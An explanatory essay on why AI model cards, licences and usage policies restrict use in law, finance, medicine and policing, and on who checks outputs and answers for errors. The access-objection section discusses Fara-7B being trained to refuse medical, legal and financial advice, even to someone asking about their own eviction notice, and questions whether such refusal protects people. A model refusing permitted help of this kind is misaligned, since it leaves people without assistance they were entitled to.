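# Human oversight of AI outputs in high-stakes domains: why model cards restrict legal, financial, medical and law-enforcement use

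## What is a model card, and what does it say about high-stakes use?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes the model's intended uses, test results, limits and out-of-scope uses. A use is out of scope if the developer did not design or test the model for it, or thinks nobody should use the model that way. Developers who release models for research often list decisions in law, finance, medicine or policing as out of scope, and tell users to check every output themselves.

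In 2025, Microsoft Research published a Transparency Note for Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files on a user's behalf. A Transparency Note serves as a model card for a whole system, in this case an application that can run on various language models. In the note, Microsoft does not recommend the software for "high-risk decision making (e.g. in law enforcement, legal, finance, or healthcare)". The restriction applies even though Microsoft built Magentic-UI around human control. The announcement, *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, presents the agent as a prototype for studying how people can oversee such systems.

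### The Magentic-UI note, clause by clause

Magentic-UI is a research release, meaning a model or tool that a developer publishes for study and experiment without the testing a commercial product would need. Microsoft does not recommend it for commercial or real-world applications "without further testing and development", so a company that did that work would not be going against the recommendation. Microsoft does not specify how much testing would be enough. It leaves developers to evaluate accuracy, safety and fairness for each intended use.

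Microsoft tested Magentic-UI on GAIA, a general benchmark of complex tasks for AI assistants, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. Working alone, the agent did about as well as Magentic-One, an earlier Microsoft system. It did better when it could consult a simulated user. The note contains no results on legal, financial, medical or police work, and none from a trial in which real people had to find the agent's mistakes. As far as the published evidence goes, the warning about those four fields reflects a lack of testing rather than a measured failure.

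In the next clause, Microsoft says it intends the software for domain experts who are "independently capable of evaluating the quality of outputs" before acting on them. This is a demanding standard, because these users must be able to judge an answer without the tool's help. For work in languages other than English, Microsoft wants an assessor who is both an expert in the expected outputs and a native speaker. Expertise does not lift the restriction on high-risk decisions, so high-risk legal decisions remain restricted even when the user is a barrister.

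Microsoft states the restriction twice, once more strongly than the other. In the stronger statement, it says nobody should use Magentic-UI in "highly regulated domains or high stakes situations" where a wrong output could lead to injury or damage someone's health, legal status, finances or life opportunities. The sentence naming the four fields is only a recommendation, and "e.g." shows that the fields are examples. The consequences seem to be a better guide than the fields to what Microsoft means. A landlord who screens tenants with the agent works in none of the four fields, but the stronger statement plainly applies because of the possible harm to tenants. A law student who uses it to collect reading for a seminar is working in a named field but isn't deciding anything about anyone. On that reading, a high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, legal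 position, money or livelihood.

Microsoft warns that outputs may include errors, fabrication or speculation, and makes users responsible for assessing their accuracy. It says all decisions that draw on the system should be made "with human oversight" and should not rest solely on its outputs. Because of the word "solely", a loan officer who reads the agent's summary, glances at one bank statement and signs has arguably met the requirement.

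Human review is a person's check of an AI output before anyone acts on it. Human oversight is broader and includes all the ways people monitor, correct, override or stop a system. Magentic-UI has a good deal of built-in oversight. The user approves a plan before the agent starts and can interrupt it at any time. The agent asks for confirmation before steps it classes as high-impact or irreversible, and it needs permission to visit any website outside an approved list. These controls govern what the agent does but do much less to establish whether its answer is right, so a user could approve every step of a search that ends in a false conclusion. Microsoft offers little guidance on checking the answer beyond advice to treat it with "appropriate skepticism".

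The code also has an autonomous mode that turns off the human controls. Microsoft discourages using it for anything other than benchmark tests, because it lacks the same safeguards and has not had the same safety testing. Microsoft has since turned the project into *MagenticLite*, which runs on smaller models, and keeps the older version on a separate branch of its repository.

### Where the form came from

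Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They argued that people who wanted to use a trained model had no way of knowing its systematic errors in advance. For example, commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and such faults tended to emerge only after the people affected reported them. Models had no equivalent of the datasheets that came with electronic components. The group proposed a record of one to two pages with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

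The "intended use" section has three fields, for primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the out-of-scope field on warning labels on food and toys, and their examples were minor technical limits. A text model might be unsuitable for passages under 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or an image model might handle only black-and-white pictures, in which case the developer should point users to a better one. The more serious questions are under "ethical considerations", where the developer states whether the model might inform decisions about "matters central to human life or flourishing", such as health or safety, and whether any known uses are especially fraught.

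Both sample cards in the paper contain a restriction that is not purely technical. One covers a smile detector, which its developers call unsuitable for detecting emotion because the people who labelled the photographs recorded only how faces looked. The other covers a classifier of toxic online comments, which is "not intended for fully automated moderation" or for judgements about specific individuals. Model cards have therefore included a demand for human involvement from the beginning.

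The advice in the smile detector's card also followed from measured error rates. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men overall. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience and would be most useful where finding a smile mattered more than finding its absence, as in an app that picks out fun moments. Later cards rarely support their high-stakes clauses with measurements of this kind.

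The group wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, so they wanted cards used alongside outside audits and adversarial testing.

### How the wording varies

By 2022 the out-of-scope field had expanded from technical limits to whole areas of life. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022) is the card for an open multilingual language model built by a large research collaboration, and Mitchell is its first listed author. It puts all "high-stakes settings" out of scope because the model produces content that "appears factual but is not correct". Its glossary links the phrase to systems classed as high-risk or unacceptable in the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. Readers could therefore look up what "high-stakes" covered, which they can't do with most later cards.

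Microsoft's cards differ from each other nearly as much as they differ from BigScience's. *MAI-DS-R1* documents a version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft trained further. *Fara-7B* (2025) and its successor, *Fara1.5-4B* (May 2026), cover small models that operate a web browser. The *UserLM-8b model card* describes a model that plays the human user in a conversation, so that researchers can test chatbots against it. Microsoft's *Model Card for MAIRA-2* covers a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays, and Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* covers a family of models that work with medical text and images.

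| Model | Developer | Fields or decisions ruled out | Checking asked of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience | Biomedical, political, legal and finance domains; scoring people for jobs, education or credit | None |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Microsoft | Medical and legal advice; safety-critical systems; decisions on finances, security or well-being | Human review or automated validation in sensitive or high-stakes settings |
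| Fara-7B | Microsoft | Commercial, high-stakes or regulated domains | Human monitoring; verification of outputs, especially in high-stakes or regulated domains |
| Fara1.5-4B | Microsoft | Legal, health and financial advice; decisions on legal status, housing, employment or credit | Human monitoring; verification before acting on outputs |
| UserLM-8b | Microsoft | None by name; commercial or real-world use without further testing | Expert assessment for languages other than English |
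| MAIRA-2 | Microsoft | Any clinical use | None specified; the user bears "sole responsibility" |
| MedGemma 1 | Google | Direct use in diagnosis, patient management or treatment | Independent verification of all outputs |

None of the seven mentions law enforcement, so the Magentic-UI note is unusual in doing so. BigScience's reference to the AI Act covers policing indirectly.

In two of the cards, Microsoft advises against high-stakes uses but also gives guidance for them. It places medical advice, legal advice and high-stakes decision support out of scope for MAI-DS-R1, then recommends human review or automated validation for anyone deploying the model in "sensitive or high-stakes scenarios". It tells Fara-7B users to avoid high-stakes and regulated domains, but also to verify outputs especially carefully in them. Microsoft may expect some people to ignore the restrictions and want them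 to at least be careful, or it may not have meant the restrictions as strictly as they read. Either way, a hospital's lawyer and its software team could cite the same card for opposite conclusions about whether a use is allowed. Microsoft also doesn't consistently call for human review, since the MAI-DS-R1 card accepts automated validation instead.

Developers justify these restrictions mostly by what a model is, and say little about how often it errs. Microsoft notes that MAI-DS-R1 "is not a medical device" and "is not a lawyer", which is true of every language model, including very accurate ones. Microsoft went further with Fara-7B and trained it to refuse medical, legal and financial advice or approvals, which the company classes as tasks needing professional oversight. Because part of the restriction is built into the model's behaviour, users will encounter it even if they haven't read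 the card.

The UserLM-8b card has the research-only clause in almost the same words as the Magentic-UI note, but without the list of domains. The sentences on other languages, inherited biases and security weaknesses are also nearly identical. Microsoft Research evidently reuses standard paragraphs, so any one of them is weak evidence of a considered judgement about a particular model. The list of domains may be missing because few people would ask a simulated chatbot user for a diagnosis. The card does revive one of the original purposes of the out-of-scope field by directing anyone who wants help with a task to an assistant model, Microsoft's Phi-4.

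Cards for medical models restrict particular uses within medicine. Microsoft permits research use of MAIRA-2 but excludes patient care, and says it did not extensively test the model's accuracy and reliability in application settings or its fairness across patient groups. Google's restriction on MedGemma is less clear. Google intends the model as a starting point for developers, who must adapt and validate it for their own purpose, and does not intend its outputs to "directly inform" diagnosis or treatment. The largest text model in the family scored 89.8 per cent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 25.7 per cent on the harder MedXpertQA, so how competent it appears depends heavily on the test. On its page for the newer MedGemma 1.5, Google DeepMind lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the uses, above a footnote with the same limitation on diagnosis and treatment.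 The listed uses are compatible with that limitation if "directly" means without a developer's adaptation and validation.

Microsoft's guidance for Fara1.5-4B contains a similar tension. It puts production use out of scope unless the user adds testing and safeguards, but recommends MagenticLite as the way to run the model "for both research and production".

Microsoft also sells AI for some of the fields that its research notes exclude. Its *Copilot for Legal* reviews contracts and drafts legal memos. For Microsoft Scout, an agent that handles email, files and web forms, Microsoft excludes uses that need guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions. Its general disclaimer about agents urges "caution" rather than avoidance in finance, insurance, healthcare, law and housing. The Magentic-UI note therefore lists four fields in which Microsoft will not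 vouch for a prototype, but it does not rule out all AI in law or medicine.

### Cards, licences and usage policies

A model card provides information about a model. A licence is the legal permission to copy, change and use the model, and it can attach conditions. A usage policy is a company's rules for customers of its AI service, which the company can enforce by cutting off access. Companies also attach usage policies to models that people download, but they have to enforce those through the licence.

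MedGemma has all three documents, and they set different limits. In the card, Google advises against direct clinical use. The licence, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), allows clinical use, but anyone who distributes the model must seek approval from the health regulator where applicable. They must also pass Google's restrictions on to the next user as an enforceable term. If a user breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. The terms incorporate Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids "automated decisions" in finance, law, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare. On its face, that ban does not cover a decision that a person makes with the model's help, so whether it applies depends largely on whether the person is really deciding.

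BigScience deliberately linked its documents for BLOOM. The model came with a Responsible AI License, which prohibits particular uses, and the model card refers readers to the licence for the detailed list. BigScience explains on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site that the uses ruled out in the card informed the licence's restrictions. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) use BLOOM as a case study and argue that ethical charters, licences and technical documentation depend on one another. For instance, a lawyer cannot judge whether a language model breaches privacy law without knowing how much of its training data it memorises.

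Microsoft releases Magentic-UI and both Fara models under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the software "without restriction". It includes the licence in the same *Magentic-UI* note that advises against high-risk decisions. Microsoft's card for Fara-7B lists "N/A" under acceptable use policy, but refers a few lines later to tasks that violate "usage policy". Any legal force such advice has must come from outside the licence.

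The documents make the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, responsible for checking its outputs. The deployer might be a hospital or a bank, rather than the developer that built the system. Microsoft states in *CxrReportGen-Premium*, its documentation for another chest X-ray model, that the user bears "sole responsibility and liability" for any use, including verifying outputs.

### Measuring the check

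A deployer's staff can carry that responsibility only if they catch errors well enough. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence or one's own judgement should prevail.

Two figures describe a reviewer's performance. The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer catches, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose a clerk checks 100 AI-written summaries, of which 10 contain a serious error. If the clerk stops 6 of the 10 and also sends back 9 of the 90 sound ones, the detection rate is 60 per cent, the false rejection rate is 10 per cent, and 4 bad summaries still go through. Neither figure means much without the other, because a clerk who sent back all 100 would have a perfect detection rate but would be no use as a reviewer.

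## Why are law, finance, medicine and policing singled out?

Developers rarely explain why they name these fields. Their internal rules, and research on how models fail, suggest several reasons. Some are stronger than others, and they do not all justify the same restriction.

### Who bears an error, and whether anyone can undo it

A patient, a defendant or a loan applicant usually has no say in whether the professional handling their case uses AI. If a bank officer relies on a faulty summary, the applicant can lose the loan and never find out why. Microsoft (2022) recognises this in its *Responsible AI Standard*, the internal rules for its product teams. When a system will inform decisions about people, the team must identify who will use its outputs and, separately, whom the decisions concern.

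This is a good reason for caution about decisions about other people, but it doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash or lease. It also applies just as strongly to hiring and school admissions, which Microsoft does not name in the Magentic-UI note.

Many errors in these fields are also hard to reverse. Police can release a person they arrested by mistake, but they cannot undo the arrest. A patient whose doctor misses a tumour may lose the months in which treatment would have worked.

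However, some errors within each field are much easier to reverse than others. A lawyer can correct a draft contract before anyone signs it. Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Microsoft declined to support the traffic stops because it judged the technology too immature to limit the harm from mistakes. It noted that misidentification can lead to improper arrests, with women and minorities at greater risk. It agreed to a proof of concept for the two prison uses, on condition that people kept control and staff received training. The customer and the technology were the same in all three cases, so the decision depended on the use.

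### Licences and duties

In most countries doctors and lawyers need a licence and owe patients and clients duties that a regulator or court can enforce. A model can't hold a licence or lose one. Microsoft hints at this reason with the phrase "professional oversight" in its card for Fara-7B.

The licensing argument holds however accurate models become, because a licence gives the client someone to complain about as well as certifying knowledge. But it fits some of the four fields better than others. Many of the bank employees who approve loans have no personal licence, and a police officer's powers come from public office. It is also a better argument for human review than for avoiding AI, since a doctor who consults a model still has a licence and still owes the patient a duty of care. Who pays when an error gets through is a separate legal question.

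### Errors that read well

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Cortico, a health technology company that tests models on diagnosis, thinks the biggest danger is a model that errs in "nuanced, highly confident, medically correct language". *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adds that models cannot reliably signal when they are unsure, even though developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it.

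Fluent errors are more dangerous in these four fields mainly because they are corrected late or not at all. Models write just as fluently about restaurants, but a diner who follows a confident recommendation to a closed restaurant finds out on arrival. A client might not learn for years that a model misread a clause in their contract, and a patient might never connect a bad outcome with the advice that caused it.

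### Evidence for each use

A good score on a general benchmark does not show that a model is fit for a particular job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged". At the start of 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Magentic-UI's result on GAIA is therefore weak evidence of whether it would summarise a credit file correctly.

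Microsoft made this principle a rule in its 2022 Standard. Under goal A3, "Fit for purpose", a team must define the problem behind each intended use, choose performance measures, identify the types of error that matter, and set criteria for release. It must then test the system and give customers evidence that it suits each use. If that evidence is missing, or new evidence counts against a use, the team must either stop advertising that use and tell customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system.

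An intended use is much narrower than a field. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) defines it by who will use the system, for what task, and where. "Healthcare" would be too broad, but "ward nurses summarising discharge letters in a hospital" might qualify. Good results in that setting would not show that the system was safe for a patient's relatives to use at home.

Teams must also document how well a model's output represents the concept it stands for. Microsoft gives the example of systems said to infer emotions. Scientists do not agree on what an emotion is, so a high accuracy score may only show that the model's output matches the labels people gave the data. Policing has a similar problem because arrest records are an imperfect guide to who commits crimes.

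Goal T2, "Communication to stakeholders", requires teams to publish a system's limitations, "including uses for which the system was not designed or evaluated", and to describe how far the test results apply to uses outside the evaluation. In the *Magentic-UI* note, Microsoft meets the requirement on limitations by writing that the system "was not designed or evaluated for all possible downstream purposes".

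Under these two goals, a team releasing a research prototype can either collect evidence for a particular medical task or disclose that it has none, which takes far less work. Microsoft collects such evidence when it wants to sell a medical product. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, evaluated Copilot Health, a consumer service that answers health questions. The company also ran large-scale automated tests that clinical and safety experts helped design.

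### Sensitive Uses

A lack of testing can't explain why Microsoft names these four fields in particular, since nobody tested Magentic-UI for wedding planning either. Goal A2 of the Standard offers a likelier explanation. It requires every team to check whether its system meets the definition of a "Sensitive Use". If so, the team must report it to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and follow any extra requirements that come out of a special review. In the template, Microsoft defines a Sensitive Use by three triggers. The use or misuse of the system could:

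- affect a person's legal status or rights, or their access to credit, education, work, healthcare, housing, insurance or welfare, including the terms on which they get it;
- cause someone significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights.

The stronger of the two restrictions in the Magentic-UI note closely follows the first two triggers. It shares "legal status" and "life opportunities" with the template, and the second is an unusual phrase to share by chance. The restriction doesn't mention human rights, but the next sentence mentions law enforcement, and Microsoft's training page uses policing as its example of a threat to human rights. The same page lists financial and healthcare services among those that an AI system might cause someone to lose. "Legal" probably comes from "legal status". The decisions excluded in the Fara1.5-4B guidance also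 follow the first trigger. If this reading is right, the four fields are shorthand for the longer list in the triggers.

In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* response, which the OECD publishes, Microsoft distinguishes Sensitive Uses, which are allowed with extra governance, from "unsupported" uses, its internal term for those that are out of scope. Microsoft reports that its Office of Responsible AI received more than 450 Sensitive Use cases between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for customers, and of those about a fifth were in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth in financial services. Microsoft has rewritten the Standard since 2022 but kept the three triggers in substance.

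Microsoft applies different rules to the same triggers. Inside the company, they lead to a review. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibits customers from letting an application make decisions with such consequences "without appropriate human oversight". In the Magentic-UI note, Microsoft tells people not to use the software for such decisions at all. The difference presumably reflects how much Microsoft has tested each system and how much control it keeps after release.

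### How often current models err

The best recent measurements of AI error are of medical advice, and they vary widely with what counts as an error. *First, do NOHARM* has one of the more realistic designs. Wu and colleagues took 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made 1,000 variants of them. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. The researchers then counted the cases in which following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm.

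In the study's 2026 revision, the rate ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases across 24 recent systems. Tools that look up medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. Over 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test the model should have recommended but didn't. This makes checking harder, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice.

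A broader definition of error gives much higher figures. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health and counted a response as a failure if it contained any unsafe advice or left out anything needed for safety. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 12.8 per cent of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90.8 per cent. Both models now have successors. Most models recognised emergencies, with success rates of 88.7 per cent or more, but awareness of contraindications (reasons not to give a particular treatment) ranged from 18.4 to 94.3 per cent. A hospital that tested only for emergencies would have missed how poorly some models handled contraindications.

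Newer models do well on the narrower task of catching serious illness. Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer in Cortico's test, missed 12 of 640 serious cases, or about 2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra missed 14, but it missed 11 of the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer, so that one disease seems to account for most of its failures. Someone who knew only Astra's overall rate would trust it far too much with pancreatic cancer patients.

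Cortico's figures are probably too favourable. Its *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* documentation says the cases Cortico left out turned out to be harder than the ones it kept. AI models also wrote the reference answers, and Cortico ranked some of those models. A check by clinicians was still in progress.

None of these percentages can be used as an error rate for law or finance. By the logic of goal A3, how often a model misses a cancer is not evidence of how often it misstates a filing deadline or misreads a company's accounts, so each of those tasks needs its own test.

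### What greater accuracy changes

As models improve, fewer people suffer from wrong decisions. This weakens both reasons for restriction, because it reduces the total harm from errors that affect third parties or cannot be reversed. But the people affected by the remaining errors still had no choice and may have no remedy, and a more accurate model still has no licence or duty of care.

Wu and colleagues point out that high accuracy may make people more likely to accept a model's remaining errors, because of automation bias. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad ones. Twenty bad summaries get through. If the error rate falls to 2 per cent and the reviewers relax and catch only half, 10 get through. The public is better off, but the reviewers now stop 10 errors instead of 80. If the remaining errors are concentrated in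 one kind of case, as Astra's apparently were, the people affected get little protection from either the model or the reviewers.

Developers can completely remove only one of these reasons, the lack of evidence for a particular use. They need a good result in a realistic test of that use, not just a better general score. A restriction based on missing evidence should therefore be temporary, and developers should revisit it when anyone runs such a test.

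### The access objection

Critics can object that blanket restrictions hurt people who cannot afford a professional. If they can't ask an AI about a lease, they may have to sign it without advice, so for them the relevant comparison is between an imperfect model and no help.

*First, do NOHARM* offers some evidence that withholding medical advice can be more dangerous than following an AI system's. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical doctor who did nothing in every case, and found potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 24.6 per cent for the worst of the 24 systems.

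The comparison has limits, though. A doctor had already found these cases difficult enough to refer, so doing nothing was probably riskier than it would be for most people with a health question. A doctor had also written up each case with the patient's record to hand, whereas patients describe their own problems less completely. Microsoft's 2026 report gives the example of a Copilot Health user who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight, though the two together can point to a blood clot. Microsoft designed the service to ask follow-up questions for this reason.

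Defenders of the restrictions can also point out that a warning on one research prototype leaves people free to use other tools, including some that developers have tested for the purpose. But Copilot Health launched in May 2026 only to selected adults in the United States. People ask Microsoft's consumer products, including Bing search, more than 50 million health questions a day, and many will use whatever system is available.

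People without access to a professional are often the least able to spot a bad answer. Microsoft intends Magentic-UI for experts who can judge its outputs independently, but someone who could do that for a legal question would have less need of a lawyer. This counts against relying on users to check outputs, because the check is weakest for the people who most need help.

The objection is strongest when people seek information about their own affairs. It is much weaker for decisions about others, since a tenant gains no access to justice when a landlord uses an untested agent to reject rental applications. The Magentic-UI note's restriction on high-risk decisions is therefore easier to defend than Microsoft's choice to train Fara-7B to refuse medical, legal and financial advice. Fara-7B refuses to help a person who asks about their own eviction notice, and only a test on such questions could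 show whether the refusal protects them or leaves them worse off.

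## Do the restrictions bind anyone, and who answers for an error?

Microsoft can train Fara-7B to refuse questions about an eviction notice, but it can't stop someone who downloads the model from retraining it to answer them. Whether a restriction binds anyone depends mostly on the document that contains it. Advice in a model card binds nobody by itself, while a licence condition binds whoever accepts the licence. A usage policy has the most force when the company also hosts the model.

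### What a lender could do with Fara-7B

Suppose a small lender wants an agent that reads loan applicants' details on the web and recommends whom to refuse. This use is commercial, high-stakes and regulated, so it goes against all of Microsoft's advice in the Fara-7B card. But the MIT licence requires only that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. The lender would not breach it by processing loan applications, or by retraining the model to stop refusing such tasks. The acceptable use policy is marked "N/A", so there are no obvious separate terms to breach either.

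Microsoft also has no practical way to recall Fara-7B. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, recorded more than 81,000 downloads in one month, and people can run their copies wherever they like. But Microsoft controls Foundry, its own cloud service, and can close the account of anyone who runs the model there.

Under the MIT licence, Microsoft provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage that results. If the agent misreads an applicant's income, the lender therefore can't expect Microsoft to cover the loss.

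A rejected applicant who sued the lender could still cite the card's advice as proof that the lender had a clear warning. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) compares such restrictions to cautions about "off-label" medicines, those prescribed for purposes the regulator has not approved. Off-label prescribing is often legal, but a doctor who ignores a specific warning may have trouble defending the decision.

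### Licences that restrict use

Some developers put restrictions in the licence itself, so users have to treat them as obligations. BigScience's licence for BLOOM forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, requires users to follow an acceptable use policy that bans the unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine.

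Meta's ban mostly repeats what the law already requires. The hospital's doctors are licensed, so they could use Llama without practising medicine unlawfully. But BigScience's ban applies to them however well they check the output.

Either developer would struggle to discover a breach, since it can't see what people do with a model on their own servers. These conditions probably work best on organisations that check licences before installing anything, and those organisations may also be the most likely to follow a model card.

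### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Companies that host their models can go further. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, named seven high-risk areas for its Claude models: law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. If a business used Claude to advise consumers in one of these areas, or to make decisions about individuals, a qualified professional in the field had to review the result first. The business also had to tell its customers or end users that it was using Anthropic's services.

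In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed the rule, or at least its description of it. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the requirements apply when Claude's outputs are "consumer-facing" and not in dealings between businesses. The clause that took effect on 15 September 2025 was broader. It covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", according to the copy in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements* from ConductAtlas, an independent service that monitors companies' terms. If a bank's staff used Claude to rank loan applications, only they would see the ranking, so the announcement suggests that the rule wouldn't apply. Under the wording of the clause, it would apply, because a refusal directly affects the applicant.

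The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone delivers it as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The bank must also tell the applicant that it used AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the seven areas have become eleven and no longer include automated journalism. Credit, public benefits and decisions on legal status, such as asylum, now have their own entries.

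A business does not need a reviewer for general information, or for internal research and summaries that are not the final recommendation. If the bank's officer asks Claude to rank the applicants, the rule applies. If the officer asks for a summary of each file and then ranks the applicants personally, it probably doesn't, even though a summary that leaves out half an applicant's income could lead to the same refusal.

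Anthropic also waives review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned, where the law allows. An insurer can pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation alone, but needs a reviewer to pay only part of it. This fits the concern about errors that harm third parties, since the insurer bears the cost of a mistaken payment. The exceptions don't include loans, so a bank needs a reviewer even to approve one. That is defensible, because a loan can harm a borrower who can't repay it.

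Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic regards the duties for high-risk uses as unchanged. On the wording alone, the duties seem to have changed somewhat. A "qualified professional" has become a "qualified person", who may qualify by experience where no licence is necessary. In 2024 Anthropic told customers that "your business is responsible" for the accuracy of the information, but it now says the qualified person "remains responsible".

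Anthropic treats policing differently from the other fields. In 2024 it banned official law-enforcement uses apart from back-office work and the search for missing persons. In 2025 it simplified the wording, without meaning to change what it allowed. The current ban covers making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute or sentence someone, or to grant or revoke early release. Human review doesn't lift the ban, so a detective may not ask Claude whom to investigate, even if the detective checks every fact and makes the final choice. Police and courts can still use Claude for legal research and analysis.

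Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards are adequate, so the ban isn't absolute. The restrictions on a police force could therefore depend on a contract that the public has never seen.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI requires human review too, but says much less about the reviewer. From 29 October 2025 it prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and listed 13 areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance and law enforcement. ConductAtlas (2026) found the wording unchanged in late July 2026.

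OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), published on 21 October and in force from 20 November, refer to high-stakes "actions" instead. These include decisions as well as transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The difference matters for agents, because an agent that files a tenant's court form after the deadline may lose them the case without deciding anything about them. OpenAI had already gone some way towards this in *Using Operator in line with our policies*, which tells users of its agent not to automate stock trades and other investment transactions.

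OpenAI has also made the list of areas open-ended by introducing it with "such as". A company can no longer argue that its use is exempt just because the list omits its field.

OpenAI has a separate rule for advice that requires a licence. The October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The current version bans "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice. A start-up that sells an automated divorce adviser must still involve a lawyer. But the rule no longer seems to apply to someone who asks ChatGPT about their own divorce, because they are not offering a tool to anyone.

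Law-enforcement uses now need OpenAI's review and approval before they begin. OpenAI also says approved customers must preserve human judgement and accountability in high-stakes decisions. It is therefore willing to consider some uses that Anthropic's standard terms rule out.

| Policy | In force from | When a person must review | Who must review | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 6 June 2024 | Advice to consumers and decisions about individuals in seven areas | Qualified professional in the field | Banned, with exceptions for back-office work and missing persons |
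| Anthropic, 2025 | 15 September 2025 | Advice and decisions directly affecting individuals or consumers | Qualified professional in the field | Reworded without an intended change |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 12 November 2026 | Recommendations in eleven areas, before advice or a decision | Qualified person with authority to change the result | Making or suggesting decisions banned |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 29 October 2025 | Automated high-stakes decisions in 13 areas | Not specified, except for licensed advice | Human review of high-stakes decisions |
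| OpenAI, 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Automated high-stakes actions in any sensitive area | Not specified, except for licensed advice | Prior approval, plus human judgement |

### Does anyone enforce them?

Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw a customer's access. Under its September 2025 policy, Anthropic could act if it learned of a violation. It now needs only to suspect one, as Rijo points out, and it can warn the customer or limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

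There seems to be no public case of either company cutting off a customer for skipping human review. The enforcement they describe mostly concerns other conduct. *Our commitment to community safety* explains how OpenAI closes a user's account and bans their other accounts, mainly in connection with violence. Anthropic's 2026 announcement discusses fake news sites and networks of fake accounts.

A missing review is much harder to detect. Anthropic may be able to see that a bank sent Claude a thousand loan applications, but any review by the bank's officers happens elsewhere. Neither usage policy requires customers to keep records of their reviews. Unless a whistleblower or a lawsuit reveals what happened, a customer who approves every output without checking it looks much the same from outside as one who checks carefully.

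OpenAI used to check more in advance. According to its changelog, developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then relied on automated and manual monitoring for violations. Prior approval would not have shown how carefully people review outputs either, but it let OpenAI ask who the reviewers would be. The new approval rule for law enforcement lets OpenAI ask this again in that field.

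The rules may have more effect through customers than through the AI companies. Cornelißen warns teams building products on Claude that a client or their own legal department can now hold the explicit wording against them. Before signing a contract, a hospital buying such a product could ask the vendor to name the qualified reviewer.

### How developers write the cards

For models that people download, the card is often the only guidance on high-stakes use, and many cards give very little. Gao and colleagues collected 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing open-source software and models. They searched for ethics-related terms, removed near-duplicates and irrelevant documents, and analysed the remaining 265 by hand.

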